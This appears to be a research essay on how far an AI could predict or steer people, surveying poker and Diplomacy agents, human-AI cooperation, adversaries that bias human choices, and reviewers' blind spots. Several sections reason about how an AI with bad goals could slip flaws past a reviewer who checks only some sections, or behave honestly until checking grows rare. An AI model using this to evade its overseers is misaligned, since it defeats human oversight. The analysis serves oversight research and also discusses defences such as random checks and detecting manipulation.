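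But Wang and colleagues warn that a program can predict behaviour well without matching what causes it. Short programs, like Shannon's list, also hide knowledge. The language model that proposed the code had been trained on much human writing, and they note that it could draw on existing theories of how people play. A domain-restricted AI would have to find a good program without that help. In a game this simple, it might manage by trying short programs and keeping the one that predicted best.

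### Bluffing without a model of the opponent

All these machines predict their opponents, but Pluribus, a poker program that Facebook AI and Carnegie Mellon University built in 2019, beat professionals without predicting their play. According to Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* (2019), it learned by playing against copies of itself, used no records of human games, and did not adapt to the people it later faced. Computing its basic strategy took eight days, and renting the computing time would have cost less than $150.

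In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13. It won about five big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). Luck alone would produce a result like this only about 2% of the time. In a second test, three professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 2.3 big blinds per 100 hands.

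The need to bluff in poker follows from the rules, so Pluribus's bluffing doesn't show that it understood people. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and one player, who holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, bets another 100. To call, the opponent must risk 100 chips for a chance to win 200, which is worth doing if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold every time, and the good hands earn nothing extra. If the bettor bluffs too often, the opponent can profit by always calling. When exactly a third of the bets are bluffs, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding.

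Pluribus found strategies of this kind by trial and error, playing against copies of itself. After each practice hand, the training program calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done, and made the better ones more likely. A version that bet only with strong hands would have done badly, because the copies would have learned to fold whenever it bet.

In a game with two players where one player's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), this approach comes with a guarantee. Let u(a, b) be the first player's average winnings when they use strategy a and the opponent uses strategy b. The first player can choose the strategy whose worst case is best:

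v = max_a min_b u(a, b)

This is called an equilibrium strategy. Because v is the worst case, the strategy wins at least v on average against every opponent, including people with habits that nobody has studied. In matching pennies, for example, flipping a coin guarantees an even result on average, but it wins nothing extra from a predictable opponent, since left and right do equally well against a coin. In poker, however, many mistakes lose money against an equilibrium strategy, so a program that plays one can beat people without knowing which mistakes they make.

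The guarantee doesn't extend to six-player poker. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) points out that an equilibrium can be a losing strategy when there are more than two players. Facebook AI gives the example of a game where each player chooses a spot on a ring and tries to be as far from the others as possible. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many such arrangements, and players who each pick a different one will end up unevenly spaced. Nobody proved that the AI, Pluribus, would win. The evidence that it could is its record against the professionals. Facebook AI suggests that poker suits this kind of training because players have little opportunity to communicate or collude.

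### When players need shared conventions

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They all give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time, and one player's unit can support another's attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play.

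The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player version of the game, which is zero-sum. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand, and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Another program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of the time, which shows that DORA was not close to a perfect equilibrium. It still beat the human experts without having learned anything from human games.

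In the seven-player version, Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against other programs. One was DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). Another was SearchBot, a stronger program that also used human games. Seven equally good players would each score 14.3% on average.

| One player | Six opponents | Average score of the one |
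|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Agent that began from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA was almost unbeatable among copies of itself, but it did slightly worse than average at a table of SearchBots. It also did badly with agents trained the same way from a different random start, so the difficulty was not specific to human habits. In Diplomacy, an order to support an attack works only if it matches the attack exactly, so players who follow one convention will do badly among players who follow another, even if both are equally good. The agent that began from human play had learned conventions that fit the other programs. These opponents only imitated people, and DORA still did better than average against DipNet, so the results don't show how it would have done with six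 human players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a later approach that penalises an agent for straying too far from human play.

Cooperative games depend on conventions even more. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two small examples. In the competitive game, the AI expects a perfect opponent and plans for a reward of 3, but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects a perfect partner and plans for a reward of 8, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1.

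One study used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many onion soups as they can. Sixty people each played with one of three kinds of agent in five kitchens. Two kinds had trained only with other agents, and the third had trained with a simple model of human players. Teams with the third kind scored higher in three kitchens and about as high as the best of the others in the remaining two. Overall, they scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other kinds.

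One of the failures involved a single bit of information, whether people would walk clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen. The self-trained agents expected everyone to walk in one fixed direction for a given part of the task. People had no preferred direction, so the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way.

If success depended on ten such conventions and the partner gave no hints, a self-trained agent would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching them all. But people give hints by moving, and they also adapt. Carroll and colleagues saw players work out where an agent was going and get out of its way. The researchers think this adaptation may be why the agents trained on human data had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation.

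There was also little human data. For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and used half of them, about 18,000 individual moves, to build the model. Each move was chosen from six possible actions, so the model can't have learned more than about 47,000 bits from them. The real figure must be far lower, because a person walking towards a pot is easy to predict. Even the upper limit is less than half a percent of what an English speaker learns about English.

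### Cooperation without human data

Later researchers found ways to do without the human games. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately, so that they would settle on different conventions. They also saved a copy of each agent from the start of training and another from halfway through, to represent less skilled partners. They then trained another agent to cooperate with all 96. Paired with a program that imitated people, this agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game. A version trained without the less skilled partners delivered 4.7.

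In a study with 114 people, the final agent scored higher than one trained with a model of human players, and people preferred it as a partner. It never trained on human games, but some information about people still influenced its development. Strouse and colleagues used tests with simulated partners, including the program that imitated people, to help choose which agents to try with real people. The decision to include clumsy partners also reflects something they knew about people, although they could equally have justified it as a precaution against any unfamiliar partner.

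Scores continued to improve in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the best agent, which had trained with partners that followed a range of conventions, beat the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner.

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training one agent in many different kitchens, so that it would have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, training an agent with copies of itself in kitchens drawn at random from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. With real people, it scored higher than agents that had trained with a varied population of partners in a single kitchen, and people rated it as more cooperative than any of the alternatives. *Automatic Curriculum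 Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also varies the kitchens during training, and reports better results than earlier methods when the agent plays with real people in kitchens it has never seen.

These results show that general training can replace much, though not necessarily all, of the specific knowledge about people that seemed necessary in 2019. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game is inadequate for testing whether agents can coordinate with unfamiliar partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure in a version of the game that also has tomatoes. When a person who disliked onions tried to make tomato soup, an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless. The agent had not been trained with partners who wanted something other than the highest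 score.

### The game between an AI and its overseer

An AI with bad goals would be playing both kinds of game with its overseer. To get anything approved, it would have to produce work that the overseer can follow, with familiar notation and the expected level of detail. If it had developed its own conventions through self-play, as DORA did, the overseer would probably reject its reports as gibberish. This counts in favour of keeping an AI ignorant about people as a safeguard.

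But a mathematics AI is of little use to its designers if nobody can follow its proofs, and the papers and textbooks it learns from are full of the conventions for writing them. By the time the system is useful, it will have learned most of the shared language it would need to mislead someone.

Hiding a flaw in readable work is more like poker, because the reviewer's mistakes help the AI whether or not it predicted them. Suppose a proof has ten sections, and the reviewer has time to check three and catches any flaw in those. An AI that puts a flaw in a random section gets it past the reviewer 70% of the time, whichever three they choose. If the reviewer always checks the first three, an AI that knows this will succeed every time. If the reviewer chooses at random, even an AI that has studied the reviewer for years can't do better than 70%.

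Random checks therefore remove the value of knowing where the reviewer looks, but they don't affect how well an ignorant AI does. The reviewer can lower that AI's success rate only by checking more, and checking nine sections chosen at random would hold it to 10%. Random checks also don't help the reviewer catch errors they fail to recognise when they read them. If they always miss a certain kind of mistake, they will miss it in whichever sections they check.

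The comparison with poker is also limited because Pluribus had the complete rules and could play as many practice hands as it needed. A domain-restricted AI might not know that anyone reviews its work, how much of it they check, or what happens after a rejection. Without this information, it would be hard for the AI to practise usefully against copies of itself. But the rules of a review process can be very short. Specifying how many of the ten sections a reviewer will check takes less than four bits. Designers who rely on the system's ignorance would have to keep these rules from it as well as facts about human psychology, and a company's technical documents might well describe the rules.

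## Steering people's choices with a small model of how they learn

Shannon's machine exploited habits that its opponents already had, but an AI that needs an overseer's approval may have to change what the overseer chooses. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested how well a program could steer people's choices in three simple tasks after learning only from a record of other people's choices.

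### Practising on a simulated person

The researchers first fitted a small recurrent neural network to the recorded choices. A recurrent network carries a few numbers from one step to the next and updates them after each choice and its outcome, so it can serve as a simulated player with a memory. They then froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, to make the simulated player behave in a particular way. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

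The adversary learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps. Dezfouli and colleagues judged that practising on real people would take far too long, so they used the recorded choices in place of a huge number of attempts on real people.

In the first task, people chose 100 times between a left and a right square, and some choices earned them a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It tried to make people prefer one side, the target, but had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side over the game. The simulated player was built from earlier games by 484 people, published in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The adversary then played against 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time. It had learned to place most of the other side's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely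 to choose that side, so the target seemed to pay better.

The second task tested whether people could withhold a response. Over 350 trials, they had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of trials. The adversary could choose only when the rare symbols appeared, without any information about how the person was doing. The model of people's behavior was fitted to data from 770 people who saw the rare symbols at random times. People made 9.5 errors on average with random timing, while 139 new people made 11.7 with the adversary's timing, or 23% more. The adversary put more of the rare symbols near the end, when people were more likely to respond to them by mistake.

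In the third task, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount. The researchers fitted the simulated investor to 232 people whose partner had repaid them at random. They trained one adversary to earn as much as possible, and it earned significantly more from 209 new people than random repayment did. It returned large shares at first, then smaller ones, and nothing in the last round. They trained a second adversary to make the two players' total earnings equal. With 155 new people, the gap in earnings was smaller than with either random repayment or the first adversary.

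The adversaries did somewhat worse with people than in simulation. In the first task, for example, the simulated player chose the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the fitting data may have differed from those in the test.

### How many bits the adversaries used

Dezfouli and colleagues did not calculate how much information about people their adversaries used. Their published numbers allow a rough estimate, starting with an upper limit based on the recorded choices.

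A choice between two squares carries at most one bit, so 100 choices from each of 484 people carry at most 48,400 bits in total. The second task has 770 × 350 = 269,500 responses, but nearly all were correct, which makes them easy to predict. At an error rate of 9.5 in 350 (2.7%), each response carries at most 0.18 bits, for a total of about 48,000. For the trust task, the researchers sorted investments into five sizes, so each investment carries at most log₂(5) = 2.32 bits, and ten investments from each of 232 people carry at most about 5,400 bits in total.

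The fitted network gives a second estimate, which is lower because the network keeps only part of the information in the data. According to the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, the three networks had ten, eight and three cells, each holding one number that the network carries from step to step. Networks of this kind and size have roughly 400, 300 and 100 adjustable weights, depending on how the inputs are coded. A standard approximation allows ½ log₂(n) bits per weight, where n is the number of recorded choices, because the data can't justify greater precision. This comes to five to nine bits per weight.

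| Task | Limit from the recorded choices | Estimate from the fitted network | Effect on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a side | 48,400 bits | about 3,100 bits | 70% chose the target, against an even split of 50% |
| Withholding a response | about 48,000 bits | about 2,700 bits | 11.7 errors instead of 9.5 |
| Trusting a partner | about 5,400 bits | about 600 bits | the selfish adversary earned significantly more |

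The adversary for the first task was a larger network, with about 19,000 weights. But it was trained only against the simulated player, so it couldn't have learned more about people in general than the simulated player contained. During a game it also received the current player's choices, which added at most 100 bits. In the second task it received no information about the current player, so the extra errors came entirely from knowledge about people in general.

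A few thousand bits is much more than the hundred or so in a sentence about a common bias, but it is only about 1/4,000 of what Mollica and Piantadosi estimate an English speaker knows about the language. The count of a few thousand bits also leaves out less prior knowledge than the count of 16 bits for Shannon's machine, because these networks received everything that happened in the game and learned what to remember.

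Some of the steering may not require any records of people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a textbook machine-learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how well each option pays. Against the simulated human player, this adversary got the target chosen 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on human data. Its improvement over an even split was about 30% as large. A domain-restricted AI could easily know about Q-learning, since it is part of computer science. However, the researchers didn't test this adversary on real people, and they took the Q-learner's settings from Dan and Loewenstein's work on human choice, which may have given the adversary a little information about people.

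### A psychological principle instead of a fitted model

Dan and Loewenstein had created the two-square task for a competition in which research teams tried to bias people's choices as much as possible under the same limit of 25 rewards per side. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Some entries fixed every reward in advance, and others reacted to the player.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem wrote the most effective entry by hand, as they describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). They started from the idea that people are attracted to regular patterns, without fitting a model to anyone's choices, and made the rewards on the target side follow a pattern that was easy to notice. The program's 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved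 after training on 484 people.

Stating that idea to a reader of English takes about as many bits as the sentence about repeated claims. Turning it into a program took more bits, and the designers could draw on a lifetime of dealing with people. But they describe several of their design decisions as arbitrary, which suggests they didn't need precise knowledge to get the settings right.

The best entry that fixed its rewards in advance was about five percentage points behind. It couldn't use information about the individual player, so general knowledge about people seems to be enough for most of the effect. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the winning schedule in the organisers' own analysis used a psychological model called CATIE, which combines a few tendencies, such as following trends, repeating the last choice and exploring. This schedule beat those based on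 Q-learning or intuition.

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concluded from the competition that quantitative models steer people most successfully, while Shani-Narkiss and colleagues took their own result as evidence for qualitative principles. The two teams were probably comparing different entries, since the hand-written program could react to each player and the CATIE schedule apparently could not. Either way, a short description of human tendencies was enough to win.

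### How small a model of choice can be

Even a ten-cell network may be larger than necessary. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted very small networks to choices in six tasks where animals or people learn from rewards. They compared these networks with classical models from psychology and neuroscience, including more than 30 for the animal tasks. For monkeys, rats and mice, networks with one to four cells predicted choices better than any classical model and about as well as larger networks.

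The human tasks were more complicated, with three or four options or two decisions in a row. Networks with two to four units still beat every classical model that tracked the same number of changing quantities, but the most accurate networks had five to 20 units.

A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 weights, which would take only 320 to 640 bits to store at eight bits each. Finding the right weights takes much more data. A network fitted to one animal needed between 500 and 3,000 choices before it outperformed the classical models, and the people in these experiments had made only 150 to 200 each. Ji-An and colleagues reduced the data needed from each individual by training a large network on all the subjects and then training a small one to copy its predictions for that individual. In one of the mouse tasks, the number of choices needed from each animal fell from 3,000 to 350.

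Finding the small network took more information than one would guess from its size. In the human task with four options, 918 people supplied up to about 300,000 bits. To model one overseer this way, an AI would need either a long record of that overseer's decisions or a shorter record plus records from many other people.

LaFollette et al., in *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, used an automated search to find a model of learning that is a short formula instead of a small network. This model predicted people's choices better than traditional models in eight of nine published datasets.

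These comparisons show which model predicts best, but not how much any of them leaves unexplained. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure for this:

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

E_naive is the average error of a crude guess, E_model is the error of the theory after fitting its parameters, and E_best is the smallest error that any rule could achieve with the same information. The estimate of E_best came from a lookup table containing the best single prediction for each question, based on many people's answers to it. If the crude guess has an error of 100, the theory 62 and the lookup table 60, then the theory achieves 38 of the possible 40 points of improvement. That makes it 95% complete, even though it still makes large errors.

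Fudenberg and colleagues got this 95% figure for cumulative prospect theory, which uses a few parameters to describe how people value risky bets. The theory allows for people treating losses differently from gains and overweighting some probabilities. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) found that a version with only two free parameters was almost as complete as the full theory, and came close to language models, which reached about 99%. The two-parameter version also fitted artificial data much worse than the full theory did, so it didn't fit people's choices just because it was flexible enough to fit anything.

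Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, measures a theory's flexibility in bits, as roughly the logarithm of how many distinguishable patterns of answers it can produce. For a set of 50 simple lotteries, one two-parameter theory scored 2.7 bits (about seven patterns) and another scored 7.4 (about 170). A system that already had the second theory would need fewer than eight bits to adapt it to a particular person's answers. This doesn't count the bits needed to state the theory or to know that it applies to people.

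Small models work better in some settings than in others. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the best existing model of how people try to imitate random sequences, such as coin tosses, was only 24% complete. The 95% figure for lotteries also depends on having data from the people in question. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out that a theory scores lower if we have to guess its parameters and many of the possible values fit badly. An AI that had read about prospect theory but never seen an overseer's decisions would have this problem.

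### What simple models leave out

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, found evidence that people use richer memories than many standard simple models allow. In their experiment, 862 people chose repeatedly among four options, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points. The amounts drifted over time, so people had to keep learning.

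The best classical model had six parameters. It kept a running value for each option and included a tendency to repeat or switch choices. For people outside the fitting data, it predicted 60.6% of choices, compared with 25% for random guessing. A flexible recurrent network predicted 68.3%.

Eckstein and colleagues replaced parts of the classical model with neural networks to find out what it was missing. Letting the running values change by any rule raised accuracy only to 60.8%. Letting the model also use the other options' values raised it to 65.4%. Adding a separate memory of past rewards and choices closed the remaining gap. In this model, a run of earlier rewards could affect the response to new rewards for several dozen choices.

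A system that used the simple model would miss about a fifth of what the best network could predict, since applying the completeness formula to these accuracy figures gives (60.6 − 25) / (68.3 − 25) = 82%. The loss could matter more for steering than for prediction. People were more likely to stay with an option if its reward had just gone up, whereas the classical model showed the opposite pattern, so an adversary that practised against that model could learn to do the reverse of what works on people.

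These results suggest that steering people with a textbook formula is harder, but they don't show that the model has to be large. Dezfouli and colleagues simulated players with recurrent networks, which have a flexible memory, and ten cells were enough for the two-square task. Ji-An and colleagues studied people on a task that closely resembled this one, with four options whose rewards drifted, and networks with up to 20 units best fitted their choices.

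### Detecting the steering

Small models can also help reveal manipulation. In *Attractor Inversion* (ICML 2026), George, Iyer and colleagues used four-unit networks to study how adversaries affected people in the two-square and withholding tasks. For each task, they looked for "fixed points", levels of preference that another outcome of the same kind would leave unchanged.

George and colleagues expressed preferences as log odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of choosing a particular option. In the two-square task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 without an adversary to +1.11 with one, or from a probability of 44% to 75%. They conclude that the adversary changed the whole pattern of how people responded to outcomes, instead of pushing them one choice at a time.

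They propose fitting a small network to each user's log, finding this fixed point, and raising an alarm if it moves outside the normal range. They also found that people's fixed points before any manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be to it (correlation −0.60). The roughly 36% of people who resisted the adversary had been almost indifferent between the options at the start. A company could use these initial fixed points to choose overseers who are hard to steer, but an adversary with access to the same records could use them to choose easy targets.

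The main obstacle for overseers would be collecting enough data. At one comparable decision a day, collecting even 500 choices, the low end of Ji-An and colleagues' range, would take more than 16 months. The alarm might also go off without any manipulation, since a reviewer should trust a system more if its work has improved.

### From two squares to a technical report

The participants in these experiments had almost no information except the rewards, which the adversary controlled. They made quick, nearly identical choices for a cent at a time, and had no reason to suspect that anyone was steering them. An expert reading an AI's report, by contrast, can follow its argument, test its claims and ask a colleague. The AI doesn't pay the expert for each approval, and the expert may not learn for months whether a decision was right.

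Effects also tend to be smaller outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' program had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations. They cite an analysis of nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, that put the average effect at 0.04 after correcting for the tendency to publish successes. They think their program might also work less well in a more complex setting, although a better design could make it stronger. Persuasion by conversation needs separate evidence because it gives a system many more ways to influence someone than the timing of a reward does.

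*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar et al., 2026) studied a situation closer to giving advice, in which an AI attacked the small human-AI team it belonged to. The people in the team decided how much influence to give each member. A model of their behaviour based on principles from cognitive psychology performed only somewhat worse than the stronger alternative, so here too, general principles gave the attacker much of what it needed.

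The trust game is the task in Dezfouli and colleagues' study that most resembles oversight. An AI controls the quality of its own work, and therefore what its reviewer learns about its reliability, though it doesn't control the reviewer's income. If the reviewer checks less after a run of good reports, an AI with bad goals could do honest work until checks became rare. It wouldn't need a detailed model of the reviewer, since game theory covers players who cooperate early to profit later. The company could remove the incentive by fixing the amount of checking regardless of a system's record, but it would then have to spend as much time checking systems that had earned its trust.

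## Inspectors and auditors: weaknesses predictable from general principles

An AI with no data on people might predict some of its overseers' weaknesses from general facts. Every overseer has limited time and attention, and most have interests of their own, such as keeping a job. Experiments with people who search images, audit factories and classify photographs show how accurate such predictions would be.

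### Why searchers miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied the share of images that contained a target. When it fell from 50% to 1%, people missed targets four times as often, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering the prevalence alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%.

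Misses may be even more common when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on unreliable evidence, predicts the direction of this effect without any facts about people. Engineers developed much of it for radar, so it could easily appear in a technical training set. The theory assumes that each image gives the searcher a score, x, for how much it seems to contain a target. Scores average 0 for images without a target and d′ for images with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The searcher's sensitivity, d′, measures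 how reliably the searcher can tell the two kinds of image apart.

The searcher reports a target whenever the score is above some threshold, called the criterion. A score of x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from an image with a target as from one without. If a fraction π of the images contain targets, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the searcher should report a target when

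(π / (1 − π)) × exp(d′x − d′²/2) > 1

Solving for x gives the best threshold:

t = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln((1 − π)/π)

At 50% prevalence the logarithm is zero, so the best threshold for a searcher with d′ = 3 is 1.5, halfway between the two averages. The searcher then misses about 7% of targets. At 1% prevalence the best threshold rises to 3.03, slightly above the average score of an image that contains a target, so the searcher misses 51% of targets.

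Missing half the targets sounds careless, but it minimises the total number of mistakes. For 1,000 images of which ten contain a target, the expected numbers are:

| Threshold | Targets missed | False alarms | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (best at 50% prevalence) | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| 3.03 (best at 1% prevalence) | 5.1 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

The theory predicts that misses become nearly eight times as common when targets are rare, but in the baggage task they became only four times as common. An AI that knew only the theory would correctly expect its reviewer to overlook a larger share of flaws when flaws were rare, but it would overestimate the increase.

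### Trained readers and rare cancers

Only about 0.3% of the cases that radiologists read in breast cancer screening have cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, which raised prevalence only to about 1%. The practice's 14 radiologists, who each saw about eight of the test cases, missed 30% of the cancers.

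Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. So most of the missed cancers were visible to a trained reader who expected to see them.

The comparison is imperfect because the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, each test case had only one reader, and the radiologists believed they were dealing with real patients. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful, which would have reduced the difference.

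Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people much less willing to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations, and had no significant effect on their sensitivity. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, since the less precise studies tended to find larger effects, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to include. Some studies have also failed to replicate the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, for example, found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

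Feedback also matters. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was larger when searchers found out after every image whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. The effect can reverse when people sort items into categories without feedback. As one category becomes rarer, they start to include items in it that they would previously have left out. An AI that relied on the theory would therefore need to know whether its overseer gets feedback, because in some tasks a wrong guess would lead it to predict the opposite of what happens.

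The misses also have rival explanations. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get so used to pressing the button for "absent" that they press it too soon. If these accounts are right, people miss rare targets partly for reasons unrelated to choosing the best threshold. An AI could still predict that its reviewer would miss more targets when they are rare, but it might be wrong about which ones.

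Overseers can use the same research to defend themselves. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert cases with known answers to measure how many cancers their staff miss. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short block of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, although prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* points out that the effect is hard to remove, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen each image.

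### Bias as a good use of limited time

Evans and colleagues call the low-prevalence effect "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, because it is usually wise to doubt a report of something very rare. Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, offers similar explanations for many other biases. A researcher using this approach describes the problem a person has to solve, lists the methods a mind could use and the time and effort each would take, and then works out which method gives the best results for that time and effort. If people make the errors that this method would produce, the bias may be a side effect of saving effort.

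One example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Someone who starts from that number and adjusts it step by step will stop too early if further steps aren't worth the effort.

Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether to check a report. A thorough check takes three hours and catches any flaw, while a missed flaw takes nine hours to repair. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one report in three is flawed. If a missed flaw takes 900 hours to repair, checking is worthwhile as long as more than one report in 300 is flawed. An AI could work out that a sensible reviewer will stop checking once flaws become rare enough. But that threshold differs by a factor of 100 between the two cases, and the AI can't calculate it without knowing how long a missed flaw would take to repair.

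Critics object that researchers often fit such explanations after the fact, choosing the costs and limits that make the observed behaviour look sensible. This is easy to do with signal detection theory. If a searcher considers a miss w times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold falls by ln(w)/d′. For the searcher with d′ = 3, setting w to 7 lowers the predicted miss rate at 1% prevalence from 51% to 27%. That is four times the original 7%, as in the baggage experiment, but the same weight would also cut misses at 50% prevalence to under 2%, making the predicted increase about seventeenfold. To get a fourfold increase, the researcher has to assume that people care more about misses when targets are rare, which may be reasonable but wasn't predicted by the theory.

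The radiologists are even harder to fit. Their error rates in the laboratory correspond to a d′ of about 1.8. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, someone with that sensitivity using the best threshold would miss about 95% of the cancers at 1% prevalence, but the radiologists missed 30%. Explaining this requires assuming that they treated a miss as at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm in the clinic, and less than twice as bad in the laboratory. This is believable, because no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory session. But different results would have implied different weights, which might have seemed just as believable.

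This objection matters more for an AI trying to mislead a reviewer than for a psychologist, who can run another experiment and revise the theory's weights. The AI has to choose those weights before it acts, and if it gets only one attempt, a theory that can explain any result afterwards is of little use to it.

### Who pays the auditor

Economists had worked out much of the theory of dishonest inspection before the largest test of it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution have to submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who reports a violation risks losing the client. Let b be the value of the client's business, d the chance that the regulator detects a false report, and L what the auditor would lose if that happened. An auditor who cares only about money will lie whenever

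b > d × L

Nothing in this inequality is specific to humans. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors but did little to check their work, so d was small.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of their readings in unannounced visits. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

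The new fee was 45,000 rupees per audit. Under the usual system, factories paid about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. This suggests that some auditors had not been taking all the readings they reported.

Towards the end of the trial, the agency took readings at factories in both groups. The legal limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows the share of readings between 75% and 100% of this limit.

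| System | Auditors' reports | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central pay | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of the factories met the dust limit, while 59% of the independent readings were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%.

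Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution for the factories in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment, central pay or repeated readings. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

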